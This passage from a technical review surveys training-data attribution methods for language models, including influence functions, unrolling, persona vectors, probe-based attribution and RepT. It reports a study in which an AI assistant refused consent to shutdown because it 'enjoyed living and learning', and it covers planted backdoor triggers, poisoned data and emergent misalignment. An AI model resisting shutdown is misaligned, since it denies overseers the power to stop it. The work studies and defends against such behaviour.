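A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. An older algorithm called LiSSA instead approximates the product with the inverse step by step. It can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and it has to start again for every new behaviour.

**TracIn**, which Pruthi and co-workers published in 2020, leaves curvature out. One step of gradient descent on example z, with learning rate η, changes the loss on a test example z′ by about

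−η ∇L(z′, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

If the two gradients point the same way, training on z improves the prediction of z′. TracIn adds up the dot products of the two gradients over checkpoints saved during training, so it needs those checkpoints and a gradient for every example at each one. It ignores how later training changes the effect of an early step. The dot product of an example's gradient with itself is often large for mislabelled examples, as *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, so it can help developers find them.

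**EK-FAC** keeps an approximation of the curvature. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. The basic version, K-FAC, replaces these with two tables of a million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. This treats the inputs and gradients as independent and ignores interactions between layers. EK-FAC then measures the curvature again along the directions the two tables define, which adds another million numbers. Fitting the approximation takes a lot of compute, but researchers do it once per model, and each new behaviour then needs only matrix multiplications.

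TRAK shrinks each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which reduces millions of numbers to perhaps a few thousand while roughly preserving the products between gradients. The curvature matrix for these short vectors is small enough to invert directly. TRAK also averages its scores over several trained models. In tests on image classifiers and on language models such as BERT, *TRAK* reports that a handful of models can match methods that need thousands. For a large language model, though, even a handful of pretraining runs is too expensive. TrackStar, a 2025 method by Chang and co-workers, also uses random projections and a curvature correction, but it needs only one trained model. It scales every gradient to the same length so that a few very large ones don't dominate.

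### What influenced a reply about being shut down

Before 2023, the largest networks researchers had studied with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC to study four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

EK-FAC approximated the curvature, but estimating influence still required a gradient for every training text considered. Computing these for the whole corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining, for each behaviour to be explained. One solution was to keep only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the reply, which biases the search towards texts with similar wording. The other was to compress the gradients of many replies so that they fitted in memory together, and then compute each training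 gradient once for all of them. The search with this second method covered at least 10 million text sequences, still a fraction of the corpus.

In one case, a user told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked for its consent to be shut down. The assistant refused and wrote that it enjoyed living and learning. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that most increased the log-probability of this reply.

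For the smallest model, the top texts included a history of Anglican bishops in colonial America and a news article about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". These texts shared words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top text was a scene from an Arthur C. Clarke novel in which the computer Hal asks why the crew has to leave. Another was about a man close to death in a desert. The search limited to texts that shared words with the reply returned a conversation between the body parts of someone with chronic illnesses.

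Grosse and colleagues concluded from cases like this that role-playing comes mainly from imitating similar behaviour in the training data, not from sophisticated planning. The texts fit that explanation but don't rule out planning, because a model that planned for its own survival would presumably also have learned about survival from stories. Grosse and colleagues also hid texts whose influence was concentrated in very few words, because these often looked irrelevant, though they say such texts could be either errors or real influences. The published examples may therefore look more sensible than the full ranking.

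Choosing a measure of behaviour is also difficult. The log-probability of one exact reply is easy to differentiate, unlike the share of conversations in which a model refuses to be shut down. But a training text might make the phrase "living and learning" more likely without making refusal more likely. Concept Influence, a later method, instead measures the effect on an internal feature.

No single text had much influence on any of the eight replies that Grosse and colleagues plotted. An influence of 1 would mean that one extra copy of a text makes the reply about 2.7 times as likely. No text reached that level, and values above 0.1 were rare. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the reply. The researchers infer that the replies came from the combined effect of many texts. They also found that a text had almost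 no influence if phrases related to the reply came before phrases related to the prompt.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" checked its estimates against the PBRF, where EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA and better than plain gradient products. The study did not retrain any model without the influential texts, and it left open how well the PBRF reflects what happens in training. It also examined only pretrained models, although the replies came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. The results therefore concern where in pretraining such a reply could have come from, not why the assistant gave it. The assistant was also a chat model rather than an agent with tools.

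Some influence estimates save computation by using only the weights in a model's MLP layers and leaving out attention. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this shortcut on a very small language model. EK-FAC's accuracy score fell from 0.612 to 0.523, a noticeable loss that the paper describes as acceptable.

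### Following the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model. *Unrolling* methods follow the effect of an example through the training run itself. Suppose an example z is missing from one training step, which shifts the parameters slightly. With plain gradient descent, each later step t multiplies the shift by (I − ηₜHₜ), where ηₜ is the learning rate, Hₜ is the curvature at that step and I is the identity matrix. If z is missing from step s of a run that ends with parameters θ_T, the loss on a test example z′ changes by about

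η_s ∇L(z′, θ_T)ᵀ [product of (I − ηₜHₜ) over all later steps] ∇L(z, θ_s)

With one parameter, a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes 10% of the shift, and after 50 steps only about 0.5% remains. Where the loss is flat, the curvature is 0 and the whole shift remains. A document's effect can therefore depend on when it appears in training, which a formula based only on the final parameters can't represent.

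MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, works backwards through every update in the training run to compute the derivative of the final behaviour with respect to the weight on each training example. One backward pass covers all the examples but only one behaviour, and it has to reconstruct the states that the model went through. SOURCE, a 2024 method by Bae and co-workers, saves computation by approximating the run in segments. Sindlinger and colleagues left both methods out of their evaluation because they scale poorly to many behaviours. Even an exact derivative gives only a linear estimate of the effect of removal. For example, removing 10 from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 lowers the mean by 1.5, but the linear estimate is a drop of 1.2.

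Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured where the errors in unrolling come from. They found the true effect of an example by dropping it from one update and replaying the rest of the run. The largest avoidable error came from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Existing formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but most modern models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's update. They derived a formula for AdamW and compared the formulas by how well their estimates rank-correlated with the true effects.

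| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction data | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction data | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

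The new formula was better every time, but it was still poor at the higher learning rates. Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation, and it grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps left. Estimates are therefore likely to be worst for examples seen early in a long run, which is a problem for tracing a behaviour to pretraining. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts the size of the error for each example without retraining. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so developers could at least use it to identify which scores to distrust.

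These tests are also easier than predicting the effect of real removal. They remove the example from only one update and keep everything else about the run the same, including the order of the data. The effect of removing a document that appears many times, or an effect averaged over seeds, would probably be harder to predict.

### Whether influential examples are relevant

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find training texts with the property that a behaviour depends on. For example, a model presumably needs to have seen reflexive pronouns to prefer "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". They removed every sentence they could find with a given property from a corpus, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on what was left. For the test cases that only the first model got right, they counted how many of the ten most influential sentences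 had the property.

The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The properties were four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts, such as the capitals of countries. Sentences were ranked by their influence on the correct version of a test sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, to isolate the property.

For sentences of the "there are few cars" type, up to 86% of the top ten had the right property. The figure was at most 51% for two other patterns, at most 30% for reflexive pronouns, and, for facts, at most 35% with one corpus and at most 26% with Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest overall. But BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, scored 100% on reflexive pronouns.

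For the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the sentences K-FAC ranked highest for a fact mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France, while another 66% mentioned just one. Some of the top sentences were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to scaling gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

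An estimate can be right and still score low in this test. A model might learn about "himself" partly from sentences like "The boy hurt his knee", and most of the grammatical sentences that lacked the property were related to it in a similar way. Testing whether such sentences matter requires removing them and retraining the model, as William Dai and co-workers did in a 2026 study cited by Sindlinger and colleagues. For 15 grammatical patterns, removing the most influential sentences without the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. At least some sentences that look irrelevant therefore help to cause the behaviour.

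*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a similar result for emergent misalignment. EK-FAC influence scores for examples of bad advice correlated only moderately with an LLM judge's ratings of how wrong or overconfident the advice was. Yet choosing training examples by score changed the rate of misaligned behaviour more than choosing them by rating. The scores evidently reflect some property of the examples that the ratings don't, though nobody has identified it.

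The results for TrackStar are less encouraging. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small model on Wikipedia abstracts and used it to generate 25 short texts. For each text, they used each attribution method to pick ten training passages, took one training step on each set, and measured how much the text's probability changed. The average change was 8.9% for TrackStar's passages, 8.8% for random ones and 57.0% for BM25's.

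Berdoz and colleagues' own method reached 77.7%. It adjusts one copy of the model slightly towards a generated text and another slightly away from it, then ranks training passages by the difference in their loss between the two copies. Adjusting the model on the generated text and measuring loss on the training passages, instead of the reverse, is reasonable because the Hessian is symmetric, so swapping the two gradients in the influence formula doesn't change the result. In a small retraining check with four texts from a second model, removing the passages this method had chosen did the most damage. However, the comparison may be somewhat unfair to TrackStar, because Berdoz and colleagues left out part of its curvature correction. A single training step also favours passages with large gradients, whereas TrackStar is designed to ignore gradient size.

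### Agreement between methods

If different methods traced a behaviour to the same training examples, developers could have more confidence in the methods even without retraining the model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned language models. Four methods used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used separate text-embedding models, and three used word overlap.

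Methods of the same type agreed moderately in how they ranked the training data, but methods of different types agreed little. Agreement between types depended heavily on the task but was consistent across models. Earlier studies had found that text similarity, which takes little compute, sometimes does as well as gradients. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that this is because the methods can agree on which of two documents matters more, even when their full rankings differ.

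They conclude that each type captures a different aspect of influence and that a complete account may need several types. That is possible, but some of the methods may also be wrong, since two nearly unrelated rankings can't both be good predictions of what removing each example would do. Their experiments didn't involve retraining, so they can't rule this out.

### Capability provenance in OLMo 3

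Scores that are unreliable for single documents might still be useful when averaged over many. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, using OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. They sorted the data by 24 topics and 24 formats into 576 regions, such as "literature, customer support". They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each region, about 5.7 million in all, scored them with TrackStar and averaged the scores within each region. If the errors in 10,000 scores are independent, the average has an error 100 times smaller than a single score's, but averaging does not reduce an error that affects the whole region in the same way.

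They did this for four multiple-choice benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and two parts of MMLU test knowledge of the social sciences and of science and technology (STEM). The regional scores for SocialIQA correlated at most 0.22 with those for any other benchmark, while scores for the other three correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86.

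The region "literature, customer support" scored 16 standard deviations above the average region for SocialIQA, but 7.3 below for MMLU social sciences and 5.8 below for MMLU STEM. The region may contain something important for social reasoning, or its documents may just tend to get large scores of either sign.

To check whether the scores reflected real effects, Matlin and colleagues used *unlearning*, further training intended to make a model lose what it learned from chosen documents while keeping the rest. Within each of 24 topics, they made the model unlearn either the documents with the highest scores for a benchmark or random documents, using three seeds per topic.

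| Benchmark | Extra accuracy lost by unlearning high-scoring documents (median, percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only SocialIQA shows a clear effect in the expected direction. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the high-scoring documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. Matlin and colleagues report in their updated abstract that the selective damage also appeared in two other open models, Comma and DCLM, but that the map of influential regions differed across families of models and data.

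Even the SocialIQA result only partly validates the map. The comparison used documents within one topic, so it tests whether high-scoring documents matter more than others on that topic, but not whether one of the 576 regions matters more than another. The influence formula also requires both gradients at the same parameters, but the scores combine gradients from two versions of OLMo 3, the instruction-tuned model for the benchmark questions and the base model for the documents.

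Unlearning also differs from never having trained on the documents. Like the PBRF, it starts from the finished model and changes its behaviour as little as possible except on the chosen documents. Success therefore shows that the scores predict how the finished model responds to unlearning those documents. A model that had never seen them might have learned the same social reasoning from other texts. Testing this would require pretraining a model without them.

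## Matching examples to behaviour by activations, text and AI judges

Most gradient methods need at least one gradient for every training example. An approach that takes less compute ranks the examples by how closely they resemble the behaviour, based on their wording, another AI model's judgement, or the activations of the model under study. A similarity search would probably find both of the interchangeable blackmail documents that leave-one-out effects miss, so developers could remove them together. But a document can resemble a behaviour without having helped to cause it.

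### Supporting and contributing sources

In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish two meanings of attributing an output to a source. A *corroborative* source supports the output by stating, paraphrasing or implying it. A *contributive* source is a training document that made a difference, compared with a model trained without it. If a model answers that the moon is 3,475 kilometres across, an astronomy website that gives this figure supports the answer whether or not the model trained on it, and would support the same answer from any other model.

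Testing whether the website contributed requires an answer from a model trained without it. Worledge and colleagues suggest comparing the meanings of the two answers, not only how probable the original answer is. The website contributed if the other model answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if it answers "3,475,000 metres", which means the same as the original answer.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, which introduced TrackStar, measured how much support and contribution differ. For each of 5,415 facts, they used several methods to search all 365 million passages in the pretraining data of an 8-billion-parameter model, and kept the top ten from each method. To test support, they checked whether any of the ten stated the fact. To test contribution, they took one further training step on each passage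 and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. One of the search methods, Gecko, turns texts into vectors that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar (gradients) | 51.5% | +2.11% |

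Keyword search was much better at finding passages that supported the answer, but TrackStar's passages affected the model more than twice as much. Some of TrackStar's passages suggested a likely answer without stating it. For example, the top passage for a question about one man's native language gave his birthplace, Amsterdam.

One extra training step on a passage is a poor substitute for removing it, though. If the model has already learned a fact from the passage, training on it again changes little, so the step may understate the passage's contribution. The result also conflicts with the similar one-step test by Berdoz and colleagues, in which BM25's passages had over six times the effect of TrackStar's. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the same conflict across the field, with BM25 beating gradient methods on some benchmarks and losing to them on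 others.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training examples that a model represents most similarly to its output, but does not claim that these examples influenced the output.

### What a judge can miss

An LLM judge reads each training example and scores it for a property such as harmfulness. Unlike a keyword search, it can recognise the property in unfamiliar wording. In *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, Jiao, Gao and colleagues found that developers can sometimes select training data by prompting a language model instead of computing gradient scores, depending on how similar the data are.

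But harmful examples don't all have the same effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuning OLMo 3 on bad career advice made about 45% of its answers to a set of test questions misaligned. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues then removed a fifth of the advice and retrained, with 12 seeds per experiment. They chose which examples to remove either by influence score or with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text.

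| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Most influential, by EK-FAC | about 40% |
| Least influential, by EK-FAC | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, by WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful, by WildGuard | about 47% |

This test put WildGuard at a disadvantage because all the advice was bad. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for EK-FAC. Yet filtering with WildGuard worked no better than filtering with EK-FAC.

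One reason may be that the most influential examples differ between models. Influence scores from two seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for career and education advice. A judge that reads only the text ranks the examples the same way for every model, so it can't capture these differences.

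### Persona vectors

Activations depend on the model. In 2025, Runjin Chen and co-workers introduced *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait, such as "evil". *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how researchers prompt the model first to show the trait and then to suppress it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases.

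To screen a training example with prompt x and answer y, researchers also have the model write its own answer, y′. If a stands for the activations at a chosen layer, the *projection difference* is

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

A positive projection difference means that the training answer lies further along the trait's direction than the answer the model would have given anyway. Suppose one training answer scores 5 along v, and the model's own answer also scores 5. A second training answer scores 3, and the model's own answer to that prompt scores 0. The first training answer shows more of the trait, but its projection difference is 0 because the model already behaves that way. The second has a difference of 3 and is more likely to change the model.

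*Where is the Mind?* suggests why this might work for emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector to the model's activations. If that vector points along the "evil" direction, fine-tuning amounts to steering the model towards an evil persona, even when the examples contain only insecure code. In steering experiments, adding the direction induces misalignment and subtracting it suppresses misalignment. This supports part of the account by showing that the direction affects behaviour, but it doesn't show which training examples moved the model along it.

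A high-scoring example may also strengthen a trait that the model learned earlier. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), directions extracted early in the pretraining of OLMo 3 still steered the finished model.

### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri extended the idea to other behaviours and to preference optimisation in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. They investigated a fault that nobody had planted in the open model OLMo 2 7B. The model refuses to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. If the user adds "(no more than 50 words)", the version from before direct preference optimisation (DPO) still refuses, but the version from after DPO complies 95% of the time.

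The DPO data consisted of 378,000 pairs of answers. A pool of 20 language models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o graded them. For each prompt, the developers marked the highest-graded answer as accepted and a random other one as rejected. GPT-4o may sometimes have graded a harmful answer that kept to a word limit above a refusal.

Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs in three steps, using activations from the version before DPO.

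1. They found 150 harmful requests that only the later version complied with, and only when a formatting instruction was present. For each request, they averaged the activations at layer 20 over the compliant answer and subtracted the average over the earlier version's refusal. The mean of these 150 differences is the *behaviour vector*, b.
2. For each training pair i, they subtracted the average activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one. This gives the *datapoint vector*, dᵢ.
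3. They ranked the pairs by cosine similarity, b · dᵢ / (‖b‖ ‖dᵢ‖), which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Subtracting the rejected answer makes sense because DPO makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In the five highest-ranked pairs, with similarities of up to 0.59, the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. One of these prompts asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, with similarities down to −0.63, the accepted answer refused and the rejected one complied, so the dataset contained some pairs that favoured compliance and others that favoured refusal.

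So far, this is only an association. Xiao and Aranguri also steered the earlier version with b. This made it comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction but hardly changed its responses to plain ones. The steering result is causal evidence about the direction, but it doesn't involve the training pairs. To test the pairs, they changed the data, repeated DPO from the same starting point and counted harmful answers to 120 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

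| Change to the DPO data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap "accepted" and "rejected" in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four chosen models | 84% |

The 63% reduction is good evidence that the 30,000 pairs contributed as a group, because removing the same number of random pairs had less effect. It doesn't show that every pair contributed or that the pairs are ranked correctly within the group.

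The 78% figure measures the combined effect of swapping the labels, which removes 30,000 pairs and adds 30,000 new ones, many of which favour refusal. The new pairs could reduce harmful answers even if the old ones had no effect. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the dataset contained systematically mislabelled pairs, but the content of the top-ranked pairs is better evidence for this than the retraining result. Swapping also slightly reduced the model's performance on mathematics problems, and both filtering and swapping made it slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

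For the 84% result, the researchers looked for the models whose accepted answers were most often among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. The most effective set of four models to drop came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 differences separately and keeps the highest similarity. If the 20 models had written equal shares of the answers, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs, while filtering out 30,000 pairs removes 8%. The larger reduction from dropping models may therefore come partly from removing much more data.

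Xiao and Aranguri compared their probe with two other ways of ranking pairs. In one, GPT-5-mini rated how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. The other, LESS, ranked pairs by how closely their gradients resembled those of chosen examples of the behaviour. The probe did best when they removed 30,000 pairs, but GPT-5-mini and LESS both did better when they removed the smallest number tested. The probe therefore seems better at finding a large group of contributing pairs than at finding the few that matter most.

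Ranking the full dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge, but the $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find their 150 requests, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 candidates and had GPT-5-mini score 100 answers to each from each version of the model, both with and without a formatting instruction. That makes 3.2 million scored answers, compared with about 756,000 for judging the whole training set. For a single investigation, the probe may well have cost more than the judge. However, a smaller search might have been enough, and developers could reuse the datapoint vectors to investigate other behaviours.

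The method may not work as well elsewhere, since *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that probes, judges and gradient methods all failed to beat random filtering on most behaviours tested. OLMo 2 also only answered questions in this experiment. With an agent, averaging activations over a whole rollout could hide one harmful action among many ordinary ones.

### Concept Influence

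The projection difference looks unrelated to influence functions, but Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive one from the other. They replace the output in the influence formula with v · a(t), the activation along a concept direction v when the model processes a test input t. The direction can be a persona vector or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. The influence of a training example z becomes

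−∇(v · a(t))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Simplifying this formula gives the probe scores.

1. Let J be the table of how much each activation changes with each parameter. By the chain rule, the gradient of v · a(t) is J(t)ᵀv. The gradient of the loss on z is J(z)ᵀg, where g describes how the loss changes with the activations. (This covers only the parameters that affect the chosen layer.)
2. Ignore curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix, I. The influence is then −vᵀ J(t) J(z)ᵀ g.
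3. Replace J(t) J(z)ᵀ with I as well, which leaves −v · g.
4. The vector −g points towards activations that would make the training answer more likely. Approximate it by the activations for the training answer minus those for the model's own answer. The result is the projection difference.

Leaving out the model's own answer gives an even simpler score, the *vector filter*, which is just v · a(x, y).

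Kowal and colleagues call these scores first-order approximations of Concept Influence. The third step of the derivation assumes that a parameter change which shifts the activations on the training example will shift those on the test input in the same way. This assumption is more plausible when the two texts are similar than when one is an arithmetic problem and the other a question about revenge. The derivation makes the assumption explicit but does not show how large the resulting error is, so the scores still need to be tested by retraining.

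For their main test, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned. The misaligned halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. They ranked the examples by their estimated effect on an "evil" trait, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked, retrained, and had an LLM judge score the result. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The probe scores also beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, the two datasets closest to the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes. One would expect this if the third step works only for similar texts.

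A small part of the data could have a large effect. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of roughly 1%, but Kowal and colleagues got around 10% by training on a highly ranked subset.

| Method | Seconds to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

These times leave out the calculation of the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger.

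Using a concept direction also changed which examples ranked highest. In one case, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions picked out training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence picked out examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The second list looks more relevant, but that judgement also relies on resemblance. Removing the groups of examples chosen by Concept Influence changed the evil score more, which is better evidence.

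Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations written by people. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the whole collection raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. This result is useful for choosing data, though the harm was small to begin with and some of the improvement may come from training on less data.

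### Representation gradient tracing

RepT, a method introduced in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), combines activations with a small amount of gradient information. It gives each example a signature by joining two vectors from one layer. The first is the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer, which indicates how those activations would have to change to produce that answer. RepT ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their signatures and the signature of the unwanted output.

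The tests compared RepT with six gradient methods by planting bad examples in otherwise clean fine-tuning data and counting how many of each method's top 100 results were planted. The results below are for Llama 2 7B.

| Planted examples | Share of the data | RepT | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 99.6% | 42.5% |
| Answers changed by a trigger, "TY" | 5% | 99.9% | 8.5% |
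| "Na" given as the symbol for silver | 10% | 93.9% | 39.1% |
| Canada replaced by Korea | 10% | 92.0% | 33.8% |

RepT was also much faster than LESS on a Llama 2 7B model in which Li and colleagues had fine-tuned all the parameters, taking 0.43 hours compared with 140. On a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with a lighter method, the two took about the same time, but RepT was far more accurate.

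The planted examples did cause the behaviour as a group. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 0.53% of test requests after fine-tuning on clean data and to 100% after fine-tuning on the mixture. This evidence comes from the two training runs, not from RepT's ranking. Li and colleagues write that RepT identifies the examples and phrases that causally influence behaviour, but their main tests measure whether it can recognise members of a group already known to be responsible. Some groups were easy to recognise. In the trigger test, every example's prompt began with "TY", so a simple text search would probably have found them all. None of the six methods they compared with RepT was a text search.

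## Intervening on features inside the agent

Several of the methods above use steering to check that a direction in a model's activations affects its behaviour. Researchers can also switch off parts of the network or copy activations from one run into another, to find out which parts of an agent produce a behaviour. They often use gradients to decide which parts to test.

### A worked example

Suppose that two activations in a platform-game agent affect its score for moving right. The first, w, is 2 when the end wall is on screen and 0 when it isn't. The second, c, is 1 when the coin is on screen and 0 when it isn't. The score is

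f = 4 × min(w, 1) + c

Here min(w, 1) is the smaller of w and 1, so raising w above 1 makes no difference. The score is 5 when both objects are on screen and 0 when neither is.

**Saliency** is the gradient of the output with respect to each input, such as a pixel, or each activation:

saliency of xᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

With both objects on screen, the saliency of c is 1 and w's is 0, because w is past the point where small changes affect the score. A saliency map would highlight the coin, although the wall contributes four-fifths of the score.

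**Integrated gradients** averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, such as a blank image, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With a baseline of zero, the gradient for w is 4 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 2, and multiplying it by the change in w gives a score of 4. The coin's score is 1. The two scores add up to 5, the difference in output between the input and the baseline. This property is called completeness.

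**Ablation** replaces an activation a with a constant, usually zero or its average over many inputs:

ablation effect = f(x) − f(x, with a set to 0)

The effect is 4 for w and 1 for c.

**Activation patching** replaces the activation with its value from another run. Both objects are on screen in run A, and neither is in run B. Copying an activation from A into B gives

patching effect = f(x_B, with a set to its value in A) − f(x_B)

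Copying the wall signal, w, from run A into run B raises B's score from 0 to 4, which restores 80% of the difference between the runs. Copying c raises it from 0 to 1. Copying from A into B tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying from B into A tests whether the part is necessary for it. Copying has an advantage over zero ablation because it uses a value the network really produces.

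**Attribution patching** estimates the patching effect from a gradient:

estimated effect = (a in run A − a in run B) × ∂f/∂a, measured in run B

This lets researchers score every activation at once. For w, the estimate is (2 − 0) × 4 = 8, twice the true effect. Copying w from B into A instead gives an estimate of (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, although the real patch lowers the score by 4. Researchers who used this second estimate to choose which parts to patch would never test the wall signal.

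Completeness does not guarantee that a score is informative either. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and co-workers proved that, for sufficiently flexible models, methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to changes in its input. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

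The reason is easiest to see with a single input, where completeness forces the score to equal f(x) − f(x′), whatever the function does between x′ and x. The functions x and 4x − 3x² both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1 gives a score of 1 for both. But at x = 1, a small increase in x raises the first function and lowers the second. The theorems describe what can go wrong, so the scores may still be useful for many trained networks. Anyone who needs to know how an agent responds to a change can also make the change and run the agent.

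### Removing a buzzsaw detector

In an early study, *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) combined these scores with an intervention. They trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the end. They applied integrated gradients to the third of the agent's five convolutional layers, using the critic's estimate of future reward as the output. They then grouped the layer's channels into a few directions, some of which responded to recognisable objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

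Coins mostly raised the estimate and hazards mostly lowered it, but some scores had the wrong sign. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this happens when objects appear together. Suppose reaching the end of a level should add 2 points to the estimate, and a coin and a long wall always appear there. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and its estimates on ordinary levels would be the same either way.

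To test whether the agent used the directions, they edited the next layer's weights to remove the activations' component along a direction v. The edit is equivalent to multiplying the activations by I − vvᵀ/‖v‖², which leaves their other components unchanged. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels.

| Version | Levels failed at a buzzsaw | At an enemy moving left | At an enemy moving right |
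|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

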